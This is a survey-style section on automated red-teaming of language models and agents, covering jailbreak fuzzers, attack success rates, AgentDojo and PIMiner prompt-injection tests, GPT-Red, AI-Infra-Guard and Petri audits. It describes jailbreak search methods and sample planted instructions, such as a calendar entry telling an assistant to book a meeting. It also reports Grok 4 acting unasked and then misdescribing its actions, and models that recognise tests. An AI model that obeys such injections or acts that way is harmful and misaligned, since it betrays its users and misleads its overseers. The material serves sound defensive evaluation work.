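The average success rate across attacks is a poor measure of safety, because an attacker can use whichever attack works. The 35 attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded on an average of 22.94% of the goals, but one of them, EvoSynth, succeeded on 99%. Five attacks account for half of the successes, and the median attack succeeded on only 14.5% of the goals. Adding ten more weak attacks to the test would lower the average without making the model any safer.

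The ranking of two models can also depend on the attack. Mousetrap, which hides a request inside a chain of logic steps, succeeded on 97.5% of goals against GPT-5.2 and none against Claude Haiku 4.5. MML succeeded on 4.5% against GPT-5.2 and 75% against Haiku. Eleven of the 35 attacks never succeeded against Haiku.

Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, a guide to another testing tool, recommends running several attacks and comparing the results, because no reliable rule identifies the best attack for a given type of risk. According to the guide, success depends on the combination of attack, goal and target.

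Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks and teams of cooperating models now do best, while fixed templates do badly. The two most successful attacks, EvoSynth and X-Teaming, fit this conclusion. EvoSynth evolves small programs that generate prompts, so it searches for new methods as well as new wordings. It scored 100% on 18 of the 20 models. Several of OpenRT's developers also created EvoSynth, so an independent test would be useful.

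The number of turns seems to matter less. In OpenRT, PAIR beat the multi-turn attack Crescendo on average, and RedQueen, also multi-turn, was among the weakest attacks, although Microsoft's documentation says that multi-turn attacks tend to be more reliable than single-turn ones. PAIR also beat TAP, which is surprising because TAP adds a wider search to the same basic idea. The attacks may have had different budgets, so this isn't strong evidence against tree search.

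Using more tokens didn't guarantee better results. Against GPT-5.2, Crescendo used 6.1 million tokens and succeeded on 32.5% of goals, while X-Teaming used at most about 3.3 million and succeeded on 75.5%. GPTFuzzer, a prompt fuzzer, used the most tokens, 9.4 million, and succeeded on 11%. A perplexity filter would have caught few of the best attacks. Mousetrap's prompts had a perplexity of 17 and X-Teaming's had 15, compared with 412 for FlipAttack, which scrambles the text.

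OpenRT also scores the diversity of an attack's prompts, but this measure looks unreliable. The formula compares successful prompts with each other, yet the image attack HADES scored 0.604 for diversity against GPT-5.2, even though none of its prompts succeeded.

The paper also concludes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, aren't more robust than others. The test wasn't designed to isolate the effect of reasoning, since no model appears both with and without it. The 20 models also date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them at the top of the field. The individual rates are now mostly out of date, but the wide spread between attacks is a good reason to test newer models with more than one attack.

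### An agent that chooses the attacks

Choosing among hundreds of attacks and converters takes substantial work. In May 2026, the security company Dreadnode described an agent that makes these choices for the tester. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), the agent can draw on more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms (the paper's term for converters) and 130 scorers. Applying just two transforms in sequence allows over 200,000 combinations.

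The tester types a request, such as "see whether the chatbot will reveal the riddle's answer". The agent chooses an attack, writes a Python script that runs it, and summarises the results. If the tester then types "try Crescendo instead", the agent switches to that attack but keeps the same target and goal. Because each test is an ordinary script, the tester can read it, correct it and run it again without the agent. The catalogue also has four black-box attacks on image classifiers, including HopSkipJump.

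Dreadnode tested the agent on one model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The test used 68 goals, three attack types and five transform settings, including no transform. The attacks were TAP, Crescendo and GAP, a relative of TAP that uses a graph instead of a tree. The agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 prompts in about three hours, and the tester wrote no code.

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85%, which matches the share of attacks with a "finding" (573 of 674). But the system classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones, and it classed the other 253 as refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore be replies that the system itself classed as refusals.

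The rates for each type of attack don't fit the overall rate of 85% either. Dheekonda and colleagues give 100% for Crescendo, 100% for GAP and 96% for TAP, which can't average to 85%. They probably counted goals in one place and attacks in the other.

OpenRT tested the same model and got very different results, with Crescendo succeeding on 30.5% of goals and TAP on 80.5%. Dreadnode's test gave each attack several transforms and included some milder goals, such as writing a job advertisement with gendered language. It also used one model, Kimi K2, as both attacker and judge. These differences could explain much of the gap, and they show that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was set up.

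In their subtitle, Dheekonda and colleagues claim to cut red teaming "from weeks to hours". They measured the three hours but not the weeks, because nobody did the same job by hand for comparison. They acknowledge that a full assessment would take days, and that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. A tester who writes PyRIT scripts with a coding assistant would be a fairer comparison today than one who writes everything by hand.

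Some separate evidence suggests that automation helps. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study, co-written by Pearce and Landers, of 1,674 people who attacked language models in 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The people who automated their attacks may have been more skilled, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

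## How does a prompt fuzzer search for failures?

A prompt fuzzer keeps a pool of prompts, makes altered copies of them, and adds the copies that succeed to the pool. PAIR and TAP also use the target's replies to improve their prompts, but they normally start again for each goal, whereas a fuzzer can build up a stock of prompts that work for many goals.

### From crashes to replies

A software fuzzer changes bytes in copies of valid inputs, called seeds, until one crashes the program. Most copies don't, so fuzzers such as AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) also track which parts of the code each copy reaches. A copy that reaches new code becomes a seed, because changing it further may expose a bug.

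Much of this has to change for language models. Flipping bytes turns a prompt into gibberish, so the fuzzer needs mutations that leave readable text. A model that breaks a rule returns a fluent reply instead of crashing, so a judge has to recognise the failure. Code coverage has no direct equivalent, because a language model runs much the same code whatever the prompt says. Gohil (2025) also points out in *JBFuzz* that software fuzzers often need tens or hundreds of thousands of iterations, and with a language model each one means waiting for a reply.

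Compared with a software fuzzer, a prompt fuzzer is probably most limited by its lack of code coverage. A software fuzzer can use coverage to detect progress even when an input causes no failure, whereas a prompt fuzzer with a pass-or-fail judge can't distinguish a near miss from any other unsuccessful prompt.

### GPTFuzzer step by step

GPTFuzzer, which Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) present in *GPTFUZZER*, adapts AFL's loop to jailbreaks. It mutates templates, which are reusable prompts with a gap for the goal. For the riddle bot, a template might describe the editor of a puzzle magazine checking the answers page, with a gap for the question. The search goes like this:

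1. Fill the pool with seeds. The original experiments used 77 templates written by people.
2. Select one template from the pool.
3. Ask a language model, originally ChatGPT, to mutate it.
4. Put the goal into the gap and send the prompt to the target.
5. Have a judge decide whether the reply is a success.
6. If it is, add the new template to the pool. If not, discard it. Then return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

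GPTFuzzer has five mutation operators. "Generate" writes a new scene in a similar style, such as a quizmaster preparing question cards. "Crossover" merges two templates, so an editor from one might become a character in a play from the other. "Expand" adds text at the beginning, "shorten" condenses the template, and "rephrase" rewords it. In a test on Llama 2 7B Chat, the best template from a search with all five operators succeeded on 60% of the goals. With only one operator, the figure ranged from 23% for shorten to 47% for crossover.

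The judge is RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on ChatGPT replies they had labelled by hand. It agreed with their labels on 96% of 1,540 other replies and took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 agreed on 92% and took nearly an hour and a half. But the test was fairly easy because it used new goals with the same 77 templates and the same target as the training data, whereas a fuzzer constantly produces new templates.

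### Choosing the next seed

The fuzzer has to divide its queries between templates that already work well and templates it has hardly tried. A common solution gives each seed a score. If $\bar{r}$ is the seed's average reward so far, $n$ the number of times the fuzzer has selected it, and $N$ the number of selections overall, a simple version is

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

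The first term favours successful seeds. The second is a bonus that shrinks each time the fuzzer tries the seed.

Suppose the fuzzer has made 100 selections. It has tried the puzzle editor template 40 times, with an average reward of 0.30, and the quizmaster template 5 times, with an average of 0.20. Their scores are

$$0.30 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{4.61}{40}} \approx 0.47 \qquad\qquad 0.20 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{4.61}{5}} \approx 0.68$$

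The fuzzer selects the quizmaster, despite its worse record, because five tries give little evidence of how good it is. If the quizmaster's average stays at 0.20 and no other seed scores higher, the editor takes the lead again after 11 more tries. GPTFuzzer's own formula replaces the fraction with $2\ln N/(n+1)$. With the same constant of 0.5, it gives the editor 0.54 and the quizmaster 0.82, so the fuzzer still selects the quizmaster.

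This score can still favour one successful template and its descendants for too long. GPTFuzzer's default method, MCTS-Explore, therefore arranges the templates in a family tree, with each mutant below the template it came from. To pick a seed, it follows the highest-scoring branch down the tree but sometimes stops partway and selects an older template. It also gives a smaller reward for successes far down the tree.

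In the test on Llama 2, the best template succeeded on 60% of the goals with MCTS-Explore, 55% with the simpler score and 37% with random selection. Keeping a score clearly helped, but MCTS-Explore's five-point lead over the simpler score is less convincing because the test had only 100 goals.

### GPTFuzzer's results in 2023

Together, the 77 original templates jailbroke ChatGPT on all 100 goals, but none of them worked on Llama 2 7B Chat for 46 of those goals. GPTFuzzer then had up to 500 queries for each of the 46. When it started from the five best templates, it succeeded on all 46, using an average of 22 queries. When it started only from templates that had failed on every goal, it succeeded on 21 of the 46.

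The second result is more interesting because it shows that mutation can make a useless template work. In the earlier test, the judge wrongly accepted 2.7% of refusals. At that rate, 500 refusals would produce about 13 false successes, and nearly every search would end with one. Since 25 goals remained unsolved after 500 queries, the judge must have made far fewer such mistakes on Llama 2's replies.

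Yu, Lin and colleagues also tested whether the templates transfer. They ran GPTFuzzer on three models, then tried its five best templates on new goals and other models. At least one of the five worked on over 90% of the goals for Claude 2 and over 60% for GPT-4.

All these models are now out of date, and GPTFuzzer has become less effective. In OpenRT's test, it succeeded on only 11% of the goals against GPT-5.2. Old seeds may be part of the reason. Gohil found that existing jailbreak prompts make poor seeds because developers have often already defended against them.

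GPTFuzzer's developers had identified two other weaknesses themselves. The new templates often share phrases and structures with the old ones, and the fuzzer inserts the goal into the template unchanged, so a keyword filter could catch it. *PAPILLON* (2024) addresses the first weakness by starting with an empty pool and writing templates for each goal.

### Later fuzzers

The fuzzers that followed differ in what they mutate and how they use their queries.

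| Fuzzer | What it mutates | Feedback during the search | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (2023) | whole jailbreak templates | whether, or how often, a template succeeds | 50,000 for 100 goals in one test |
| FuzzLLM (2024) | combinations of template parts | none | set in advance |
| PromptFuzz (2024) | prompt injections | success of each seed and mutation against several defences | one for each mutant and defence |
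| JBFuzz (2025) | words in a template | judge based on embeddings | about 7 per goal |
| TurboFuzzLLM (2025) | whole jailbreak templates | success of each template and mutation | about 3 to 20 per successful goal |

FuzzLLM, by Yao and colleagues, is more a test-case generator than a search. It splits known jailbreaks into templates, sets of constraints and forbidden questions, then recombines these parts. Ten of each would give 1,000 prompts. A judge labels the replies, but the labels don't affect which prompts come next.

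*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applies fuzzing to prompt injection in the broad sense, where an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions. The attacks either extract a secret or make the target output a particular text. For the second kind of attack, the judge can in principle be a simple text comparison.

In its preparation stage, PromptFuzz applies every mutation to every seed and tests the results against several defences. With 50 seeds, five mutations and four defences, that takes 1,000 queries. It then focuses mainly on the best seeds and mutations, and uses successful examples to guide new ones. The researchers entered its best prompts in a public prompt injection contest and came seventh among more than 4,000 accounts within two hours. This ranking is better evidence than most attack success rates, because other people had written the defences.

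JBFuzz minimizes the computation in each step. It changes a template by swapping words for synonyms instead of asking a language model to rewrite it. Its judge uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Gohil reports an average success rate of 99% on nine models, with about seven queries and 60 seconds per goal. The fuzzer spent 94% of that time waiting for the target to respond. With so few queries, it can do little searching, so much of its success probably comes from the newly written seeds.

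Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept GPTFuzzer's basic loop in *TurboFuzzLLM* but looked for wasted queries. They gave both tools 4,000 queries for HarmBench's 200 standard goals. GPTFuzzer tries each new template on every goal, so it could test only 20 templates. TurboFuzzLLM drops a template if it fails on 10% of the goals (20 in this case), so it could reject up to 200 bad templates with the same number of queries.

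Against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28% of the goals and TurboFuzzLLM on 98%. TurboFuzzLLM also has new mutations and a learned rule for choosing among them, but early exit made the biggest difference. TurboFuzzLLM's success rate fell to 31% without early exit, 54% without the new mutations and 76% without the new selection rules. This suggests that GPTFuzzer's low score was largely due to the small budget.

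*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) mutates the chat template, the fixed markup that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Most users of a hosted chatbot can't change this markup, so the attack matters mainly for models that people run themselves.

### ps-fuzz and FuzzyAI

Not every tool called a fuzzer performs a search. ps-fuzz, from the company Prompt Security, works more like a small scanner because it doesn't create new attacks from the most successful ones. The tester supplies an application's system prompt, and ps-fuzz runs a list of attacks against it, such as encoded requests and well-known role-plays. A language model adapts some of them to the application. ps-fuzz then reports which attacks succeeded, and the tester can edit the system prompt and try again.

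Some attacks in FuzzyAI, a tool from the security company CyberArk, transform a request once, for example by drawing a word in ASCII art or putting the request in the past tense. Others, such as PAIR and Crescendo, use feedback. So does its genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines prompts. A tester who selects only the first kind is applying a list of transformations rather than searching, however many prompts the tool sends.

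### Evolutionary search and REPRO

The most recent fuzzers borrow more from evolutionary computing. They keep a population of prompts, and in each generation they create new prompts from the best ones and replace the rest. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a fuzzer whose attacker model is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

REPRO starts with 24 prompts. After each round, it sorts the target's refusals into six types and looks up strategies that might work against each. It chooses among strategies by their past success, relevance to the refusal and a bonus for rarely used ones, similar to the one in the seed score. The attacker model then mutates the best prompts and combines ideas from two or three of them. It also reviews its own drafts and discards weak ones before they reach the target. The three best prompts always carry over to the next round.

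REPRO also gives partial credit for near misses, such as a reply that includes some useful content before a refusal. This partial credit replaces some of the feedback that a software fuzzer gets from code coverage.

REPRO's reported attack success rate is 100% on all 36 targets, which include GPT-5-nano, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate is measured per goal under an "until success" protocol, in which the search for each goal continues until the judge accepts a reply or the tool runs out of restarts or rounds. REPRO therefore eventually found an accepted reply for every goal, but the rate doesn't show how often the tool would succeed with, say, 50 queries.

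The number of queries per search varied widely. The first round uses 24 queries and each later round uses 21, because the three survivors keep their scores. The median was 24, so more than half of the searches ended before any evolution took place. The longest used 5,589. These figures cover only the 211 searches with query logs. The paper describes these searches as covering five models, but its table lists only four different ones.

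Previous runs also contributed to the early successes. Up to eight of the first 24 prompts could come from a cache of attacks that had worked before, and REPRO's list of strategies grew from 37 to 58 as it ran. The 36 results therefore aren't independent.

A separate test on 50 goals started without the cache and allowed 100 rounds per goal. REPRO still succeeded on 100% of the goals against GPT-4o-mini and 98% against Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing strategies at random lowered these figures to 88% and 90%, and removing the step that combines prompts lowered both to 90%. Removing the analysis of refusals made no measurable difference. Each version ran only once, but random choices were enough to reach 88%, which suggests that most of REPRO's success comes from the basic loop and the stock of known strategies.

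A bigger problem is that the judge model, Qwen3-8B, both guides the search and produces the final score. If it wrongly accepts a reply, the search stops and the goal counts as a success. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge this risk and had GPT-4 rescore 365 of the replies. They write that Qwen3-8B was the stricter judge in 54 of the 60 disagreements, but their table shows the opposite. In those 54 cases, Qwen3-8B recorded a success and GPT-4 recorded a refusal.

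The table is more likely to be right. The researchers chose a sample in which about 70% of the replies were successes, and in the table Qwen3-8B labels 65% as successes. Reversing the labels would make that 35%. If the table is right, GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 replies that Qwen3-8B accepted, or 23%. The true success rate needn't be 23% lower, since a stricter judge would have let the search continue, and later attempts might have succeeded. But the paper's argument that its judge errs on the side of caution doesn't hold.

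### When many successes are one idea

A fuzzer tends to produce many versions of the same attack, because each success makes related prompts more likely to be chosen for further mutation. Simple mutations make this worse. If a template has 20 words with three synonyms each, word swaps alone can produce about a trillion versions of the same scenario.

In one of REPRO's experiments, the tool searched for a single prompt that would work for all 50 goals in a set, and found one for each of the three models tested. A count of successes can therefore be misleading, because 50 successes on 50 goals can result from just one weakness. The until-success protocol makes this harder to detect because it stops at the first success, before any second weakness can be found.

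TurboFuzzLLM's results show a similar overlap. It found 38 successful templates for GPT-4o, which Goel and colleagues then tried on 100 new goals. The best template succeeded on 69 of them and the best five together on 92. Adding the other 33 templates raised the total only to 97.

A fuzzer can make variety part of its objective. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum levels for diversity and coverage. Diversity measures how much the prompts differ, and coverage is the share of six failure categories in which at least one prompt succeeds. Forty successful prompts that all cause data leaks would have a coverage of only one sixth.

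One evolutionary search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Under the same query budget, human experts found 12 and AdvPrompter, another automated attack, found 23. Only 12 of the 47 counted as new attack patterns.

Diversity is hard to measure. REPRO compares the embeddings of its prompts, but Alotaibi and Ahmed note that prompts with different meanings can share a structure, such as a medium-length story with the request in the middle. So when the search stalls, REPRO adds seeds that vary in length, layout and the position of the request.

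A tester can also group the successes by hand. If a fuzzer finds 30 prompts that make the riddle bot reveal "a candle", and 26 of them involve the puzzle editor, one fix might stop all 26. The other four could be four separate weaknesses. After the fix, the tester can remove the editor templates from the pool and run the fuzzer again to see whether it finds anything else.

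## How are language-model agents with tools tested?

A language-model agent calls tools, which are functions that read or change data outside the model. It can therefore fail by doing something it shouldn't, as well as by writing something it shouldn't, which is the only way the riddle chatbot can fail. For example, an assistant with access to a calendar might book a meeting that nobody asked for.

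The judge has to check what the agent did, because the agent's final reply may not mention it. The attack may also arrive as a prompt injection in an email, web page or file that the agent reads. Testing an agent such as a banking assistant on a real account would be unsafe, so most tools for this job simulate the environment, some with ordinary program code and others with a second language model.

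### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test framework with four environments written in code: a Slack team chat, a travel agency, a bank, and a workspace with email, calendar and files. Each environment has a state, the stored data that the agent's tools can read and change. The researchers filled it with invented data and left placeholders where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email.

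A user task is an ordinary request, and an injection task is the attacker's goal. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These figures are for the first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 combinations, so the set has grown.

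Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which helps testers place the injection where the agent will look. Otherwise, an agent could pass the test by never opening the email that contains the injection.

Two short functions evaluate the agent by checking its output and the state of the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that can take over the agent might also take over the judge.

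### A calendar entry that asks for a meeting

Suppose Priya asks her assistant how many appointments she has on 15 May. She has three, and the description of one contains a line telling any assistant that reads it to book an hour with the sender on Friday. The test goes like this:

1. AgentDojo loads the calendar and puts the injected line into the placeholder.
2. The agent receives Priya's question with a list of its tools, and calls the one that returns a day's events.
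3. The tool returns all three entries, so the model now has Priya's question and the attacker's instruction in the same context.
4. The agent answers the question, books the meeting, or does both.
5. One function checks whether the answer is three. Another checks whether the calendar now contains a meeting on Friday.

AgentDojo reports three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task and the attack has no side effects. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Suppose 100 cases like Priya's end as follows:

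| What the agent does | Cases | Counts towards utility under attack | Counts towards targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "three" and books nothing | 60 | yes | no |
| Answers "three" and books the meeting | 15 | no | yes |
| Books the meeting and never answers | 5 | no | yes |
| Answers "two" and books nothing | 20 | no | no |

Utility under attack is 60% and the ASR is 20%. In the other 20 cases, the attacker gained nothing but Priya still got a wrong answer, which the ASR doesn't measure. An agent that refused to open the calendar would have a perfect ASR of 0% but would be useless.

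A low ASR can also mean that the agent is incompetent. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection worked. One injection told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It never fully succeeded against GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two. AgentDojo can help to distinguish incompetence from resistance to attack by giving the agent the injection task as an ordinary request, which tests whether the agent can do it.

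### What moves the success rate

In early tests, all on models that are now out of date, the attack success rate depended heavily on the set-up. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, perhaps because the attacker controls a large share of what the Slack tools return. An injection that used the correct names for the user and the model succeeded in 47.7% of all cases, compared with 23.2% when it used the wrong name for the user.

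The most effective defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted data. Priya's assistant would choose only the tool for reading the calendar, so it couldn't book anything. This lowered the ASR to 7.5%, but the tests suited this defence because many user tasks only involve reading. In 17% of cases, the tools required for the user's task are also enough for the attack.

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four of its environments to study whether security comparisons between models hold across different attack surfaces. But the attacks supplied with AgentDojo are dated. The most successful one in 2024 now succeeds in about 1% of cases against GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025. Debenedetti and colleagues intended users to add their own attacks.

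### An attacker that keeps notes

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, describe a newer attack, PIMiner, which they published with its code in August. Like a fuzzer, PIMiner reuses successful attacks, but it also writes down why an attack worked and where it fails. It has four parts:

- **A strategy library** holds one file per attack idea, with examples and known failures. It starts with only a blank template.
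- **A router** picks up to three relevant strategies for each case.
- **An attack loop** makes up to ten attempts per case and revises the injection after each failure. It also has notes from earlier cases in the same test.
- **A digester** reads the results at the end, adds new strategies and narrows the ones that kept failing.

PIMiner built its library on four models and then attacked nine. For four of the nine, the table gives the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded. IPIArena, a second set of agent tests, includes coding and browsing.

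| Target | IPIArena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 each reflect one success per set. Sonnet's 42.9% is nine cases out of 21, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 63%. Sonnet was also one of the four models used to build PIMiner's library, while the other three models in the table were not.

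On AgentDojo, PIMiner had a success rate of 53% against both GPT-5.1 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano, although Wang, Yin and colleagues write that more capable GPT models generally resist attacks better.

That 53% is still far above the 1% for AgentDojo's old attack on the same model, although PIMiner had ten attempts. Much of the advantage seems to come from the written strategies. PAIR's success rate on IPIArena against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52% when it was given the library, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker model.

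PIMiner receives accurate feedback after every attempt on whether the attack succeeded. A real attacker who plants a line in Priya's calendar can't always see what her assistant did, so they may find it harder to improve the attack.

### GPT-Red, a closed alternative

OpenAI has trained a model specifically for adversarial testing. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the model as internal-only, so nobody outside the company can run it or check its results. OpenAI keeps it separate from its released models so that attackers can't use it.

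GPT-Red learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which it trained alongside the models it attacked. It earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and those models earned one when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. As the models improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human attackers on its own copy of a prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. These figures can't be fairly compared with PIMiner's 61.9% against the same model, because the cases and the number of attempts may differ.

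OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This rate is per attempt, unlike the 84%, which is per scenario. It also measures resistance to the attacker that the model trained against, so an outside attacker such as PIMiner would be a more independent test.

### AI-Infra-Guard

An attacker may be able to exploit ordinary security flaws in the servers that run an agent's model and tools, without having to fool the model. Many of these servers are new programs set up by small teams with little security expertise. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool from the Chinese company Tencent, scans for these flaws and also tests the agent and the model. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four layers.

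| Layer | What the tester supplies | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | the address of a running service | rules that recognise known software and known flaws |
| Tools | source code, or a live tool server | a language model that reads the code or calls the tools |
| Agent behaviour | a connection to a deployed agent | adversarial conversations over several turns |
| Model | a connection to the model | jailbreaks, with a language model as judge |

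The infrastructure scan identifies a program from its responses, looks for its version number and compares this with a list of known flaws. It can verify some flaws directly, for example by downloading a configuration file that should have been private. It infers others from the version number or, in the weakest findings, from the program's name alone. If the scanner can't read the version, it reports the known flaws anyway, so a long list may be mostly problems that the owner has already fixed.

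AI-Infra-Guard can also miss outdated software. It treats a version labelled "latest" as newer than any numbered version, so a copy installed under that label a year ago could pass as up to date.

For tools, the scan focuses on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to a language model. The model reads each tool's description, so an attacker can hide instructions there. For example, a calculator's description might include an instruction to open the user's diary before every calculation. A fixed rule would probably miss this, but a language model can compare the description with what the code does.

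If the tester has access only to a live server, the auditing model has no access to the code, so it has to call the tools and evaluate their responses. Neither the attack it sends nor a reply that merely repeats the attack is evidence of a flaw.

Yang and colleagues name over-reporting as the main weakness of a language model that audits code. They therefore devote much of its instructions to what it shouldn't report, and a separate stage reviews its findings. The instructions also tell it to drop or downgrade flaws that an attacker can't trigger over a network, so a clean result is weak evidence that the code is free of them. The code may also contain a prompt injection aimed at the auditor, such as a comment that the project is safe. AI-Infra-Guard instructs the auditor to treat everything it reads as data rather than instructions, and prevents its file-reading tool from opening files outside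 the project.

The *A.I.G* page for Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard lists more than 100 programs that the tool can recognise and over 1,600 known vulnerabilities. Development is active, and Tencent released version 4.6.0 in August 2026. The tool has no login, which is one of the exposures it looks for in other software, so the page warns users not to run it on a public network.

### Petri and Inspect

An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for conduct such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. One language model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays everyone in it except the model being tested. A judge model then scores the transcript.

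The tester starts with a seed, a short description of what to explore. Suppose the seed is to test whether a village hall's booking assistant admits its own mistakes. The auditor writes the assistant's system prompt, invents a tool for cancelling bookings and plays the hall's manager. When the target calls the tool, the auditor makes up a result showing that the wrong booking was cancelled. Then, as the manager, it asks the target what happened.

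In Petri, if the target model answers truthfully, the auditor model can roll the conversation back and try a prompt more likely to produce a lie. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation, the current version has more than 170 seed instructions, and the judge model can score 38 kinds of behaviour from 1 to 10, citing specific messages to support its scores.

Petri runs on Inspect, a general framework for testing language models from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect connects to the models, assigns them roles, runs the conversations and stores logs that the tester can browse. It can also provide a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run real commands without harming the tester's computer. Petri adds the auditor, the seeds and the judge's criteria. The tester can audit a different model by changing one setting. Other kinds of agent tests need the same basic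 functions, so developers can build them on Inspect too.

A new Petri scenario takes only a paragraph to write, while a new AgentDojo task needs data, tools and checking functions. However, Petri gives the tester less control. In a scenario about booking a hall, the auditor may invent a different hall each time, and a cancelled booking could reappear two turns later. No function can check the final state, so the result depends on the judge.

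Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model on 181 seeds with two auditors and three judges, which gives 1,086 scores per model. It treats the scores as mainly useful for comparing models, because the averages depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour. Grok 4 stood out for acting without being asked and then misdescribing what it had done. Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and one of the two best-scoring targets, though the judges from Google and OpenAI limit the effect of any bias in its scoring.

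In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

### Targets that recognise a test

Many capable models can tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. Anthropic tried two remedies in Petri 2.0. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and flagged any that looked implausible for rewriting, and the researchers added more concrete detail to the seeds.

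The two together produced a median reduction of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested when they were the targets, which would lower a rate of 40 in 100 transcripts to about 21. The measure counts only suspicions that the target states. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall as well but has no firm evidence of how much.

More realism also made one result harder to interpret. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane details, and the transcripts showed that some models missed them. The researchers considered this a likelier explanation than an improvement in the models' behavior.

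*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested how well Petri's coding transcripts pass for real ones. Their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The targets' rate of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) didn't change significantly. This suggests that the less realistic tests hadn't distorted that result much, but other behaviours could be more sensitive to realism.

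Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes Dish, an add-on to Petri that replaces part of the simulation with the actual software of a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The audited model runs with the same system prompt and tools that users get. Because the auditor can't write the system prompt or invent tools, Dish can't stage every situation that ordinary Petri can.

### Environments simpler than the real ones

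AgentDojo's environments are also simpler than a real office. Each test in the 2024 version contains one request, whereas a real assistant may handle many in the same session. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection could tell the agent to wait until a later request gives it the right tools, which these tests would miss. For example, Priya's assistant might ignore the line about Friday while it counts her appointments, then act on it an hour later when she asks it to book a dentist.

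Some attacks don't require a wrong tool call. For example, a hotel could hide a line in its listing that makes the agent recommend that hotel. A defence that restricts the agent's tools wouldn't help, because the agent only has to read the listings and reply.

Attacks developed in a simulation can also work on the real system. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, and GPT-Red practised on a simulation that closely matched it. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The attacks might have failed if the simulation had been less accurate.

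## What do perturbation suites show about reinforcement-learning agents?

Reinforcement-learning agents usually learn in a simulator, where a tester can disturb the sensors, the motors or the physics and measure how far the return falls. A perturbation suite combines these disturbances with a set of tasks so that different researchers can run the same test.

### Where a disturbance enters the loop

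An agent observes its surroundings and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, describe a suite that can disturb every part of this loop. For a controller that switches a boiler on below 19 degrees, the disturbances might be:

- **Observation:** the thermometer reads 0.2 degrees too low.
- **Action:** the controller asks for full power and the boiler delivers half.
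- **Reward:** a controller that is still learning gets credit for the wrong temperature.
- **Dynamics:** somebody opens a window, so the room loses heat faster.

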